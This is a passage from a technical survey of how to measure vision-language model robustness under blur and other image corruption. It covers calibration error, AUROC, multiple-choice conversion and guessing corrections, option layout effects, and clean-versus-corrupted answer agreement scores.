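The team left refusals out of both accuracy and ECE, and these results depend on that choice. GPT-4 Vision had the lowest ECE on both sets of questions, but it also declined much more often than the others on blurred easy images and on the tricky questions. A model's ECE improves if it declines questions it would have got confidently wrong. Refusals can't fully explain the result, because all three models declined about equally often on the easy images with noise and GPT-4 Vision still had the lowest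 ECE. But the samples are small. Each point on the easy questions is based on at most 36 answers, and on fewer at high severities because of refusals.

Decisions about correctness also feed into ECE. These are the answers and confidences that Claude gave when asked where the photograph of the Togetsukyo Bridge was taken:

| Blur severity | Claude's answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Togetsukyo Bridge, Kyoto | 90% |
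| 1 | Kyoto, Japan | 80% |
| 2 | Kyoto, Japan | 75% |
| 3 | Kyoto, Japan | 70% |
| 4 | Lake Como, Italy | 75% |
| 5 | Lake | 60% |

Claude never declined to answer, and its confidence rose slightly from its true answer at severity 3 to its false one at severity 4. Its confidence at severities 1 to 3 looks sensible if the tester accepts "Kyoto, Japan", but if the tester requires the name of the bridge, Claude was 70% to 80% sure of three wrong answers. A marking rule that requires more detail than the model thought it had to give can make the model look overconfident.

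### Why calibration error can mislead

A low ECE doesn't mean the confidence values are useful. If a model states 90% for every answer and gets 90 out of 100 right, its ECE is 0, but its confidence can't help find the 10 wrong answers. Another model also gets 90 right, but states 95% for each right answer and 60% for each wrong one. Its ECE is worse, at 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 10.5 points, although its confidence perfectly separates the right answers from the wrong ones.

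AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures that separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model that always states 90% gets 0.5, the same as random confidence scores would, and the other gets 1.

In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) asked two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, to identify the dish in each of 100 food photographs from four options. Ferdous degraded the photographs in six ways that imitate phone cameras, at three severities. A language model writes its answer in pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. Ferdous compared the average probability of the tokens each model wrote with the confidence that model stated.

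Qwen2-VL's stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. In the worst condition, which cut brightness to 15% and added noise, its accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, about chance, but its stated confidence still averaged 0.87. SmolVLM mostly gave no number. In a small pilot, only one of its five replies to the best prompt contained a usable confidence value.

Qwen2-VL's token probability was much more informative until the darkest condition:

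| Condition | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong motion blur | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strong loss of resolution | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Medium low light | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The clean row is weaker evidence than it looks. The model's accuracy was 0.99 on 100 photographs, so the AUROC depends only on where its one wrong answer ranked among the 99 right ones. Ferdous singles out four conditions in which the gap between the two signals is statistically robust, but at least three of them have just one error each. The middle three rows of the table are better evidence because they have seven or eight errors each, and the gap in those rows is still wide, from 0.31 to 0.45.

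ECE does not capture nearly all of this. It was roughly 0.02 to 0.12 for both signals in most conditions, because the model was usually right and both signals were usually high. In severe low light, it rose to 0.650 for stated confidence and 0.606 for token probability. Since stated confidence hardly varies, its ECE is the difference between its typical value and the accuracy, here 0.87 − 0.22. It measures how badly the model did on the photographs and does not show which answers to distrust.

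Ferdous also tried temperature scaling, a standard fix that adjusts all of a model's confidence values with a single setting, here fitted on clean images. The setting raised a stated 90% to about 99%. This reduced the ECE on clean images from 0.090 to 0.002, because the model was right 99% of the time on them. In severe low light, where the user most needed a warning, it increased the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756.

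Fauzan and Surya got a similar result in a fog test with more images. Qwen3-VL-2B's token probability had an AUROC of 0.98 at a visibility of 62.5 m, 0.89 at 15.6 m and 0.53 at 2 m. At 2 m, its accuracy was at chance, but its token probability averaged 0.81 and its stated confidence averaged 0.90. At 15.6 m and below, in fog and in a similar underwater simulation, only 45% of answers with a probability of at least 0.9 were right. A rule that accepts answers above 0.9 might work well on clear pictures but would accept mostly wrong answers here. Asking the model to give a low number if the image was unclear didn't help, and its stated confidence at 2 m rose to 0.96.

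A tester who uses confidence to decide which answers to accept therefore has to set the threshold on corrupted images and check it at each severity. Ferdous and the fog team both suggest checking image quality before the model sees the image, which would catch the worst cases without relying on the model's confidence.

### Confidence in free-text answers and in newer models

Both of those studies used multiple-choice questions, where a model's probability is spread over only a few options. Free text is harder to score because a question such as "What is in this photo?" has several right answers, and a model that can produce all of them may give each a modest probability.

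Goloburda and colleagues measured this effect on text-only questions with five language models. They removed answers in order of uncertainty, up to 75% of them, and tracked how the quality of the rest improved. Their score compares that improvement with a perfect order of removal:

PRR = (area for the signal − area for random removal) / (area for perfect removal − area for random removal)

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of a confidence signal is 1 if the signal removes all the wrong answers first and 0 if it does no better than chance. For questions with a single right answer, the probability of the whole reply had a PRR of 0.580 and stated confidence had a PRR of 0.611. For questions with several right answers, such as naming one of the two factions in the English Civil War, these fell to 0.417 and 0.262. Blur probably creates more cases like this because it leaves several descriptions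 plausible, so an AUROC from a multiple-choice test may not carry over to open questions.

Newer models seem less overconfident than those Borszukovszki and colleagues tested. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* asked 33 models to predict, before seeing the test questions, what share of each kind of visual task they would get right. Most of the open models guessed too high, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 guessed 18 points below its actual accuracy and Gemini 3.8 Flash 12 points below. The paper also asked the models how much accuracy they would lose on degraded images. Nearly all the open models predicted that blur would lower their accuracy, and most greatly overestimated the loss. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra came much closer, though the average loss of other models still predicted their losses slightly better than they did.

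Predicting a score in advance is a different task from flagging one bad answer, and the test gave the models no way to decline. The results agree with those of Ferdous on a more closely related question, whether models reveal their own weak spots. The team compared how each model did on each kind of task with what other models' results would predict, then checked which signal followed the differences. For GPT-6 Luna, the differences had a correlation of 0.78 with token probability and −0.03 with the model's stated predictions. For GPT-6.1 Terra, the correlations were 0.49 and −0.45. Each correlation is based on only 11 kinds of task, so the values are rough.

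However, most testers of proprietary models can't use this signal, because only those two of the six proprietary models in the test return token probabilities. For the other four, a tester has only the model's written responses, including any from repeating the question.

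## Turning open questions into multiple choice

A tester can avoid string-matching rules and judges by listing the correct answer to an open question among wrong ones and asking the model for a letter. A short program then checks the letter against the key, in the same way for clean and corrupted images. But the options also help the model by letting it guess and by showing it words it might never have got from a blurred picture, so scores tend to drop less on a converted test than on an open one.

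### Why testers convert

Zhang and colleagues make the fullest case for converting open questions to multiple choice. Their benchmark VMCBench (a different project from the captioning benchmark MMCBench) turns 20 existing datasets into four-option questions. Before building it, they asked 12 models open questions from VQAv2 and scored the answers with VQAv2's official rule. GPT-4o scored 32%, which rose to 88% after people corrected the rule's mistakes. In the paper's examples, "Two sinks" scores 0 because the reference is "2", and "Streetlights" scores 0 because the reference is "street lights".

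A GPT-4o judge agreed with the human marks much better, but its scores depended on its version. Zhang and colleagues used the May and August 2024 versions to score the same answers to MM-Vet, a set of open questions with long answers. Both versions ranked the 12 models in the same order, but the August scores were consistently 6% higher because the newer version tended to give 1.0 to nearly correct answers that the older one gave 0.9. Scoring the clean answers with the May version and the corrupted ones with the August version would therefore understate the drop. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because checking a letter against an answer key always gives the same result.

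### Writing the wrong options

The wrong options, or distractors, largely determine how hard a question is. Zhang and colleagues generate them with AutoConverter, a system in which several copies of GPT-4o do different jobs. Five copies propose distractors from the image, the question and the correct answer, each imitating one kind of mistake, such as misreading the image or misunderstanding a concept. A reviewer comments on the proposals, the proposers revise them, and a selector picks the three hardest. An evaluator then rates from 1 to 5 how likely the question is to have only one right answer. If the rating is below 4, a refiner rewrites the distractors, for up to three rounds.

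One geometry question shows a circle with diameter AB, gives the lengths of AC and BC as 8 and 15 inches, and asks for the radius. The answer is 8.5. AutoConverter's distractors are 17 (the diameter), 23 (the sum of the two lengths), and 9.5 (the result of a mistake in halving 17).

Six doctoral students checked 2,400 of the 9,450 converted questions, covering every question rated below 5 and 1,101 of the 8,151 rated 5. About half of those rated 1 or 2 were sound, compared with 95% of those rated 5. The team removed the faulty questions the students found. If 5% of the unchecked questions are also faulty, about 350 bad questions remain in the final set of 9,018, or roughly 4%. The students traced 59% of the errors to wrong reference answers in the original datasets, which carried over into the converted questions.

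Options written for existing benchmarks have faults too. Piercy and colleagues had annotators recheck LVBench, a multiple-choice benchmark about long videos, and the recheck changed the correct answer on 313 of its 1,530 answerable questions. In one question, two of the four options read "RACE TO RESCUE", but only one is marked correct.

Faults like this also make a question look harder than it is. On MMMU, four small models averaged 41.8% with the original human-written distractors, 46.0% with distractors from a single plain request to GPT-4o, and 40.7% with AutoConverter's. When the team switched off the step that repairs ambiguous questions, the models' average fell to 37.8% and the evaluator's average rating fell from 4.69 to 4.28. Some of the extra difficulty probably came from questions with two defensible answers, where a model could choose one of them and still be marked wrong.

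AutoConverter writes its distractors from the clean image alone, so they aren't necessarily the wrong answers a model would be likely to give on a blurred one. For the shop sign that reads "Hilltop Bakery", a good distractor for a blur test is "Hilltop Battery", because a model could easily misread the blurred sign that way. Testers could collect such distractors by running a few models on the corrupted images and keeping their wrong answers. They would have to leave those models out of the test, since the questions would be hardest for them. Vague but true answers such as "a bakery" can't serve as distractors.

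### Reading off the model's choice

VMCBench ends each question with the instruction "Answer with the option's letter from the given choices directly." Models don't always comply, so a program has to find the choice in their replies. *ChEF* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a framework for testing multimodal models, reports that a first extraction step found a choice in 91.5% of InstructBLIP's replies to MMBench questions, 52.5% of MiniGPT-4's and 14.8% of LLaVA's.

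Those models date from 2023, but a strict scorer can still badly misjudge newer ones. The official scorer for QBench-Video, a benchmark about video quality, accepts only a bare letter. In one run by Piercy and colleagues, 562 of the 868 replies put the letter in parentheses, and the run scored 17.3%. The same replies scored 50.8% with an extractor that accepts any valid letter and passes other replies to a language model, which returns the option the reply chose or "none". Scoring then partly depends on a model again, but finding a stated choice is much easier than comparing the meanings of two answers.

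Shi and colleagues compute the probability the model assigns to each option and take the most probable one as its answer, instead of having it write a reply. In their tests on two datasets, scores varied much less with the wording of the question than when they scored the models' free replies. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and it can't record a refusal because it always picks an option.

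Testers should count extraction failures separately for clean and corrupted images. A model that answers "B" on a clean image may write "It's hard to tell, but probably B" on a blurred one. If extraction fails on 2% of the clean replies and 10% of the blurred ones, up to eight points of the measured drop come from the extractor.

### How closely converted scores follow open ones

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether converted questions rank models in the same order as open questions do. They treated a GPT-4o judge's marks on the open answers as the truth and measured how well two other scores correlated with those marks. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order of models, and 0 would mean no relation.

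| Dataset | Converted to multiple choice | Open answers, scored by rule |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| OK-VQA | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| VizWiz | 0.97 | 0.00 |

Converting the questions to multiple choice clearly works better here, partly because the prompt asked for short answers only "if possible". Rule-based scoring did much better when Ye and colleagues required a single word or phrase.

GPT-4o wrote the distractors and judged the open answers, and either role could favour some models. To test whether the choice of distractor writer mattered, the team also generated questions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The three sets ranked models very similarly, with an average correlation of 0.90.

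These correlations compare how models rank on clean images, so they can't show whether conversion preserves the size of the drop caused by corruption. If conversion halved every model's drop, the ranking would stay the same.

### How guessing shrinks a drop

Suppose a model can work out the answer to a share *a* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. With K options, it gets one guess in K right:

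accuracy = a + (1 − a) / K

If blur reduces the share of questions it can answer from 80% to 50%, the results are:

| Format | Clean | Corrupted | Drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open answers | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 37.5% |
| Four options | 85% | 62.5% | 22.5 points | 26.5% |
| Two options | 90% | 75% | 15 points | 16.7% |

Guessing raises the score more on corrupted images because the model has to guess on more questions. With K options, random guessing shrinks the drop in percentage points to (1 − 1/K) times the drop on open questions, or three-quarters of it with four options and half with two. So a model can look more robust on one benchmark than on another just because the questions have fewer options.

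Subtracting chance from both scores removes the effect. With four options, chance is 25%, so scores of 85% and 62.5% are 60 and 37.5 points above chance. The relative drop is (60 − 37.5) / 60 = 37.5%, the same as for open answers. With two options, the scores are 40 and 25 points above chance, and the relative drop is again 37.5%.

Shi and colleagues built this correction into ChEF's robustness measure, Relative Robustness for Multi-choice (RRM):

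RRM = (corrupted accuracy − chance) / (clean accuracy − chance)

In the four-option example, the RRM is 37.5 / 60 = 0.625, so the model keeps 62.5% of its above-chance accuracy. The RRM has the same formula as the retained ability that *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* uses to set severity levels.

ChEF measures RRM after changing both the image and the text. It applies one kind of noise, one blur, one weather effect and one digital corruption to each image in sequence, each at a random severity, and then crops, resizes and rotates it. It also changes the question's wording, for example with typos or synonyms, and may reorder the options. A low RRM from ChEF therefore doesn't show whether the model had trouble with the changes to the image or to the text.

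The ratio is also unreliable when a model's clean accuracy is close to chance. On ScienceQA, where questions have different numbers of options, random choice gets 35.80% and Kosmos-2 scored 34.60%, so the denominator is −1.2 points. If corruption lowered its accuracy to 32%, its RRM would be −3.8 / −1.2, or about 3.2, which would wrongly suggest that corruption had more than tripled its ability. Even LLaVA, at 46.55%, was only about 11 points above chance, so a one-point change in its corrupted accuracy would move its RRM by 0.09. A tester can set a minimum clean score above chance and report no ratio for models below it.

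Real models also don't guess each letter equally often. On MMBench, Shi and colleagues found that LLaVA and LAMM chose D more readily than C, while Shikra chose A more readily than D. If a model defaults to one letter when the image is badly corrupted, its success rate on those questions depends on how often that letter is correct. The tester can remove this effect by rotating the options so that the correct answer appears equally often in each position.

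A stricter approach, CircularEval, asks every question several times with the options rotated and counts it as correct only if the model is right every time. With four options, a model that guesses at random passes 1 question in 256. In ChEF's MMBench results, CircularEval reduced accuracy from 65.73% to 46.8% for InstructBLIP, from 43.13% to 10.24% for LLaVA and from 32.82% to 1.2% for Kosmos-2. However, a model that is right 90% of the time on each independent attempt passes only 66% of four-option questions, so a slight loss of reliability under blur can look like a large drop in accuracy.

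### Answers a model can recognise but not produce

The chance correction assumes that a model has either full information about the answer or none. Blur often leaves it with partial information. Suppose it can make out only a capital H on the shop sign. That isn't enough to answer "Hilltop Bakery" to an open question, but it is enough to pick the right option from "Hilltop Bakery", "Riverside Pharmacy", "Corner Books" and "Oak Street Bank". It wouldn't help if the options were "Hilltop Bakery", "Hilltop Battery", "Hillside Bakery" and "Hilltop Brewery", because they all start with H.

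The effect on the score can be large. Suppose the same model can answer 80 of 100 clean questions and 50 of 100 corrupted ones, and can rule out two of the four options on 30 of the 50 corrupted questions it can't answer. By guessing, it gets about 15 of those 30 right and 5 of the other 20, for a total of 70, compared with 85 on the clean questions. The chance-corrected score is (70 − 25) / (85 − 25) = 0.75, so the relative drop appears to be 25%, while the true drop in open answers is 37.5%.

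Piercy and colleagues measured how much options help on video questions. They gave Gemini 3.6 Flash six multiple-choice benchmarks in the usual format and then again with the options hidden. For the second run, a language model matched each free answer to the closest option, so both runs had the same kind of score. They also ran the normal questions without the video. The table gives accuracy in percent:

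| Benchmark | Chance | Options, no video | Options and video | Video, free answer matched to an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0 | 40.3 | 86.7 | 77.1 |
| EgoSchema | 20.0 | 47.6 | 80.6 | 73.9 |
| LVBench | 25.0 | 40.4 | 84.1 | 67.7 |
| QBench-Video | 37.3 | 49.4 | 74.7 | 66.2 |
| Perception Test | 31.6 | 37.8 | 82.6 | 69.8 |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8 | 26.7 | 68.2 | 49.3 |

Scores fell by 7 to 19 points when the options were hidden, even though the model was given the same video. Some of that drop comes from the matching, because 5% to 13% of the free answers matched no option and were counted as wrong.

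In a second experiment, three agent systems, which search a video step by step with tools, saw the options only when they had to give a final answer. Across the 18 combinations of system and benchmark, their scores were within 3.4 points of those in the usual format, and in 17 cases they were higher than the scores from matching. So the options helped mostly with choosing an answer and little with knowing what to look for. Asking a model to describe a blurred image before showing it the options probably wouldn't remove this help either.

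Some of the help from answer options doesn't depend on seeing the video. Without the video, Gemini 3.6 Flash kept 51% of its normal accuracy on average, and the Gaia agent kept 50%. Much of this is due to chance. Counting only accuracy above chance, they kept 29% and 26%, with Gemini ranging from 12% on Perception Test to 45% on EgoSchema. One EgoSchema question asks which two materials a person used to stir paint, and only one of its five options names two materials, so a model can answer it from the text however blurred the video is.

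Subtracting the no-image baseline, rather than chance, corrects for this help. On EgoSchema, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored about 61 points above chance with the video, but only 33 points above its no-video score.

Whether the help a model gets from answer options is a flaw depends on what the test is for. If the model will sort factory parts into four known types, a question with four options matches the task. But someone who photographs a blurred sign and asks what it says gives the model no options, so a multiple-choice test will probably make the model look more robust than that person would find it.

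### How the layout of the options changes scores

Even punctuation can change a multiple-choice score. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, asked the same questions in 48 equivalent layouts, combining four kinds of label (A, a, 1 or I), four ways of punctuating the label, and three ways of separating the options. They tested seven open models on five datasets and rotated the options so that a preference for one position couldn't explain the results.

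The models' rankings often changed with the layout of the options. In the paper's worst case, on A-OKVQA, LLaVA-OV ranked second from last when the options had lowercase letters in double brackets and appeared on separate lines. With uppercase letters, full stops and commas, it ranked first, and its accuracy was almost 50 points higher. On MMBench and V\*Bench, a test of fine visual detail, the top model was the same in every layout, although the lower rankings changed.

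Accuracy varies with the layout of the options partly because of how models split text into tokens. Some models split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the letter A is never a separate token and the model has to link "(A" to "A". In layouts where this happened, average accuracy fell by 43.4% for LLaVA-1.5, 30.6% for LLaVA-OV and 18.3% for Qwen2-VL, but rose slightly for Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL. Gemma-3 always keeps the letter separate, and its accuracy varied the least. The widely used benchmarks MMMU and MMMU-Pro label their options in the "(A)" style.

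Newer and larger models seem less affected by layout, but not always. On V\*Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored between 72.65% and 81.71% depending on the layout, and the 32B version scored between 78.85% and 81.54%. The 7B version scored higher in 7 of the 48 layouts. GPT-5.2-mini's range was about four points. Piercy and colleagues found that shuffling the options, or numbering them instead of lettering them, changed scores by at most 1.3 points. Their extractor helped keep that change small. On Perception Test, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave a letter for 376 of the 454 questions with numbered options, and a stricter scorer would have marked all of those answers wrong.

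Rosenthal and colleagues also removed the options and had a language model judge the open answers. They compared the resulting ranking of models with the multiple-choice ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models is in the same order in both and 0 if as many pairs disagree as agree. Tau was 0.67 on V\*Bench, 0.52 on HRBench-4K, a set of high-resolution images, and only 0.09 on A-OKVQA. So on A-OKVQA, knowing which of two models did better at multiple choice was little help in predicting which did better at open answers.

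That looks much worse for conversion than VMCBench's correlations of 0.71 to 0.97, but the results aren't directly comparable because the models and datasets differ, and Kendall's tau is usually lower than the rank correlation that Zhang and colleagues report for VQAv2. The layout probably matters too. On A-OKVQA, changing from the dataset's standard layout to one chosen on another benchmark raised the scores of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OV and Qwen2-VL by 40 to 65 points. If the comparison with open answers used the standard layout, the ranks of three of the seven models depended largely on whether they could handle its labels. The open answers are also an imperfect reference, since Rosenthal and colleagues didn't systematically check their judge.

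Using the same layout for the clean and corrupted images doesn't make the problem cancel out. Take the four-option model that scores 85% on clean images and 62.5% on corrupted ones, and suppose a bad layout spoils half of its answers, whatever the picture:

| Effect of the layout | Clean | Corrupted | Drop | Relative drop above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 62.5% | 22.5 points | 37.5% |
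| Half the answers become random letters | 55% | 43.75% | 11.25 points | 37.5% |
| Half the answers become unreadable and count as wrong | 42.5% | 31.25% | 11.25 points | 64.3% |

In both cases, the bad layout halves the drop in points. Correcting for chance fixes this when the model picks random letters. When its answers are unreadable, however, the correction makes the model look extremely fragile, because it subtracts 25 points for guesses that never earned credit. Before correcting for chance, the tester should make sure that nearly every reply contains a valid choice.

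Rosenthal and colleagues recommend reporting the exact layout, checking that the labels stay separate tokens, and adding open questions where possible. They also tried choosing the best layout for each model on a small dataset and reusing it on others. This fixed the failures of three models on A-OKVQA, but on the other datasets it changed the average score by a point or less and sometimes lowered it.

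### What option probabilities reveal

One advantage of a fixed list of options over free text is that a tester can see how the model distributes probability among the possible answers. Sui and colleagues use this in Bench-C. They convert the model's scores for the options into probabilities that add up to 1, once for the clean image and once for the corrupted one, and then compare two features of the probabilities.

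The first is the spread, or normalised entropy, which is 0 if one option has all the probability and 1 if all the options are equal:

spread = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log K

The second measures how badly the model's confidence fits its success:

gap = 1 − top probability, if the top option is correct

gap = top probability, if it is wrong

A confident right answer and an unsure wrong answer both have a small gap, while a confident wrong answer has a large one. With Δ for the corrupted value minus the clean value, and [x]₊ for x if it is positive and 0 otherwise, the Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) is

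RAS = −Δgap − [Δgap]₊ × [−Δspread]₊ − [Δspread]₊ × [−Δgap]₊

A positive score means the model's confidence fits its success better on the corrupted image, and a negative score means it fits worse. The second term adds a penalty when the gap worsens while the model's probabilities become more concentrated, which usually means the model is more confidently wrong. The third term reduces the credit for a better gap if the probabilities become more spread out.

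Suppose that option A is correct and that, on the clean image, the model gives A a probability of 0.70 and the other three 0.10 each. Its gap is 0.30 and its spread is 0.68. Here are three possible results under blur:

| Probabilities for A, B, C, D | Answer | Δgap | Δspread | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | A, right | +0.30 | +0.24 | −0.30 |
| 0.25, 0.35, 0.20, 0.20 | B, wrong | +0.05 | +0.30 | −0.05 |
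| 0.04, 0.90, 0.03, 0.03 | B, wrong | +0.60 | −0.37 | −0.82 |

The score is meant to catch changes like the one in the first row. Accuracy doesn't change there because the answer is still right, but the model has become much less sure of it. The third row gets the worst score, as it should. The second row's score is harder to defend, because the model has lost the right answer and yet scores better than in the first row, where it kept it. RAS measures whether confidence matches correctness, so testers should report it alongside accuracy.

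Across the 13 models, the mean RAS follows the more intuitive order. It was −0.709 for pairs in which the model went from right to wrong, −0.019 where the answer stayed right, and +0.462 for pairs that went from wrong to right. Sui and colleagues emphasise the hidden loss of support for answers that stayed right, but on average it is small. It is more worrying that in 22.58% of about a million clean-corrupted pairs, the gap grew while the probabilities became more concentrated.

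Sui and colleagues advise against treating the probabilities as comparable across model families. Suppose two models both change from a right answer to a wrong one, but one always gives its top option 0.99 and the other always gives it 0.50. The first model's gap goes from 0.01 to 0.99, so its RAS is −0.98. The second model's gap is 0.50 both times, so its RAS is 0. The first looks badly damaged and the second unaffected, even though they gave the same answers. The paper nevertheless ranks the 13 models by average RAS, which reflects both how corruption affects each model and how much probability the model tends to put on its top option.

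Computing RAS directly requires the model's option scores. For models that return only text, the team suggests asking the same question many times with some randomness in the replies and using the share of replies that pick each option as its probability. On 100 questions with one corruption at five severities, this gave Qwen3-VL-Plus a RAS of −0.036, compared with −0.037 from its real option scores. The two values are close, but they come from one model and a small sample. The method also needs many queries. With 20 repeats per question, testing a single corruption at a single severity on Bench-C's 849 questions would take 16,980 queries, plus the same number for the clean images.

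## Measuring agreement between clean-image and corrupted-image answers

Every score so far depends on a reference answer that someone has written or checked. Answer agreement needs none. The tester asks the same question about the clean image and the corrupted one, and counts how often the two answers mean the same thing:

agreement = questions with matching answers / all questions

Measuring agreement doesn't require anyone to know what the picture shows, so a tester can use any image, including thousands of unlabelled photos from a phone app. It also avoids the problem of wrong reference answers, which caused most of the faulty questions that VMCBench's student checkers found.

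*AutoHallusion* (2024), a method for generating questions that vision-language models tend to get wrong, uses the same logic. If a model gives different answers about whether an object exists, one of them must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. Matching answers can still both be wrong. Comparing answers also works less well for free text, where different answers such as "Togetsukyo Bridge" and "Kyoto, Japan" can both be true.

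### Deciding whether two answers are the same

String matching is enough when the answers are short. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked for yes or no, an option letter, or a single word or phrase, and compared the answers ignoring capitalisation, final full stops and stray spaces. With longer replies, string matching rejects hedged and reworded answers, so it gives a lower bound on agreement that becomes looser as the image gets worse.

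An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two such lists measures how similar the texts are. The method tolerates rewording but handles negation badly. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grant funding gave a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences gave 0.98, so any cut-off that accepted the harmless change would also accept the reversal. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that this kind of similarity mostly reflects the topic, although people also use it to mark answers. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) found the problem in its own answer scoring, where the reference answer stayed very similar to its negation.

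Choosing the cut-off can also require marked answers, which measuring agreement was meant to avoid. In *HEDGE*, Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025) group a model's answers to medical images by meaning. They tried cut-offs between 0.80 and 0.99 and kept the one that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

They also tried an entailment model, which predicts whether one sentence follows from another, and grouped two answers together if each followed from the other. By that rule, "Kyoto, Japan" doesn't match "Togetsukyo Bridge, Kyoto", because a place in Kyoto isn't necessarily the bridge. Gautam and colleagues tested how well each method's groups helped to detect wrong answers, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, and neither method was always better. On one set of X-ray and scan questions, entailment gave 0.756 and embeddings 0.707 for Qwen2.5-VL. On a set of endoscopy questions with very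 short answers, entailment gave 0.783 and embeddings 0.800.

Gautam and colleagues recommend attaching the question to answers such as "yes" or "polyp" before comparing them, and report that this helps entailment most, but their results don't support that. With entailment and the shortest answers, attaching the question lowered the AUROC in 11 of 18 comparisons and raised it in 5.

The remaining option is to ask a language model whether two answers mean the same. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked such a judge against people. In its benchmark, a language model that can't see the image has to solve a problem by questioning a vision-language model that can. The vision model answers each query five times, and the judge counts how many of the five answers mean the same as the one passed to the language model. Two annotators scored 100 of these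 sets of five answers and settled their differences by discussion. The judge gave the same score as the annotators on 66% of the sets and was within one point on 91%. The weighted kappa, which penalises large misses more than small ones, was 0.79.

A corruption test needs something simpler, a yes or no for one pair of answers, and the check doesn't report that directly. The average error gives a rough idea. It was 0.49 points per list, and each list involves four comparisons if the chosen answer counts as matching itself. So the judge and the people probably disagreed on at least 12% of the comparisons. If a judge made that many mistakes in both directions, a true agreement of 90% would appear as

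0.88 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.10 = 0.804

or about 80%. Short answers are probably easier to compare than these, because many of the queries asked for descriptions of a scene.

The judge also needs a rule for vague answers. If it accepts any two answers that could both be true, a model that goes from "Togetsukyo Bridge" to "Kyoto" to "a city" is scored as never changing its answer. The tester should require the same level of detail here as when marking answers right or wrong, and compare every severity with the clean image instead of the previous severity. Claude's three "Kyoto, Japan" answers under increasing blur agree with each other, but they no longer name the bridge. A refusal normally counts as a disagreement, so a model that declines to answer when unsure looks less stable than one that repeats a guess.

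### MMCBench's two comparisons

For MMCBench, the captioning benchmark without reference answers, Zhang and colleagues selected 1,000 hard images, on which the captions of three older models changed most under corruption, and compared them with a random selection. The 29 corruptions include the usual noise and blur as well as rotation, missing patches and a jigsaw-like shuffle. The team scored the captions with CLIP, a model that represents images and texts in the same space, so that a cosine can compare any two of them. This gives the benchmark's two scores:

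image score = sum over 29 corruptions of 100 × average cos(clean image, new caption)

caption score = sum over 29 corruptions of 100 × average cos(clean caption, new caption)

The image and caption scores both have a maximum of 2,900, but in practice they fall in different ranges. The best image score was 857, an average cosine of 0.30, while the best caption score was about 2,225, an average cosine of 0.77.

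Only the caption score measures agreement. The image score measures how well the corrupted-image caption fits the clean image. The clean caption has no matching score, so the image score can't distinguish a model that describes everything badly from one whose captions get worse when images are corrupted.

The caption score has the opposite weakness. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that a model that always writes poor captions can still score well. Their example comes from MMCBench's tests of image generators, where Lafite, an older generator, ranked first of 27 for producing similar images from clean and corrupted prompts but 26th for matching the prompt.

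The captioning results contain a similar case. On lightly corrupted random images, the small model ViT-GPT2 had a higher caption score than CogVLM (2,169 against 2,119) but a lower image score (551 against 886). Its captions fitted the pictures much worse but changed slightly less under corruption. On the hard images, ViT-GPT2 did far worse than CogVLM on both scores, but that comparison is unfair because ViT-GPT2 was one of the three models used to choose those images.

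Low caption scores are also hard to interpret. MiniGPT-v2, which tended not to describe corrupted images, came last but still scored 1,259, an average cosine of 0.43. The lowest realistic score is probably well above zero, so scoring half the maximum doesn't mean a model has kept half of its description. CLIP may also miss reversals of meaning. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues on mathematical grounds that CLIP can't represent negation accurately, so it may give "people on the platform" and "no people on the platform" similar embeddings.

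### R-Bench's remedy for repeated mistakes

Li and colleagues reject plain agreement as a measure of robustness for the same reason. If a model gives the same wrong answer to the clean and corrupted images, it gets a perfect score. Their remedy is to multiply agreement by how good the clean answer was:

relative robustness = score(reference, clean answer) × score(clean answer, corrupted answer)

In the weather example, the clean answer "sunny" scores 0.8 against the reference "clear", and the corrupted answer "rainy" scores 0.4 against "sunny". The product is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Scoring "rainy" directly against "clear" gives 0.3.

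The product stops a model from earning full marks for consistent errors. It also gives no credit for a lucky recovery, because the product is 0 whenever the clean answer scores 0. But partial scores can produce odd results. If the model had given the exact answer, "clear", on the clean image and then "rainy", its product would have been 1 × 0.3 = 0.30, slightly less than it got with the imperfect "sunny". A model that answered "rainy" both times would also get 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, although corruption didn't affect its answer.

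The product also still increases with a model's score on clean images. If two models never change an answer under corruption, and their clean answers average 0.9 and 0.6, their products are 0.9 and 0.6. The first looks 50% more robust, although neither model got worse.

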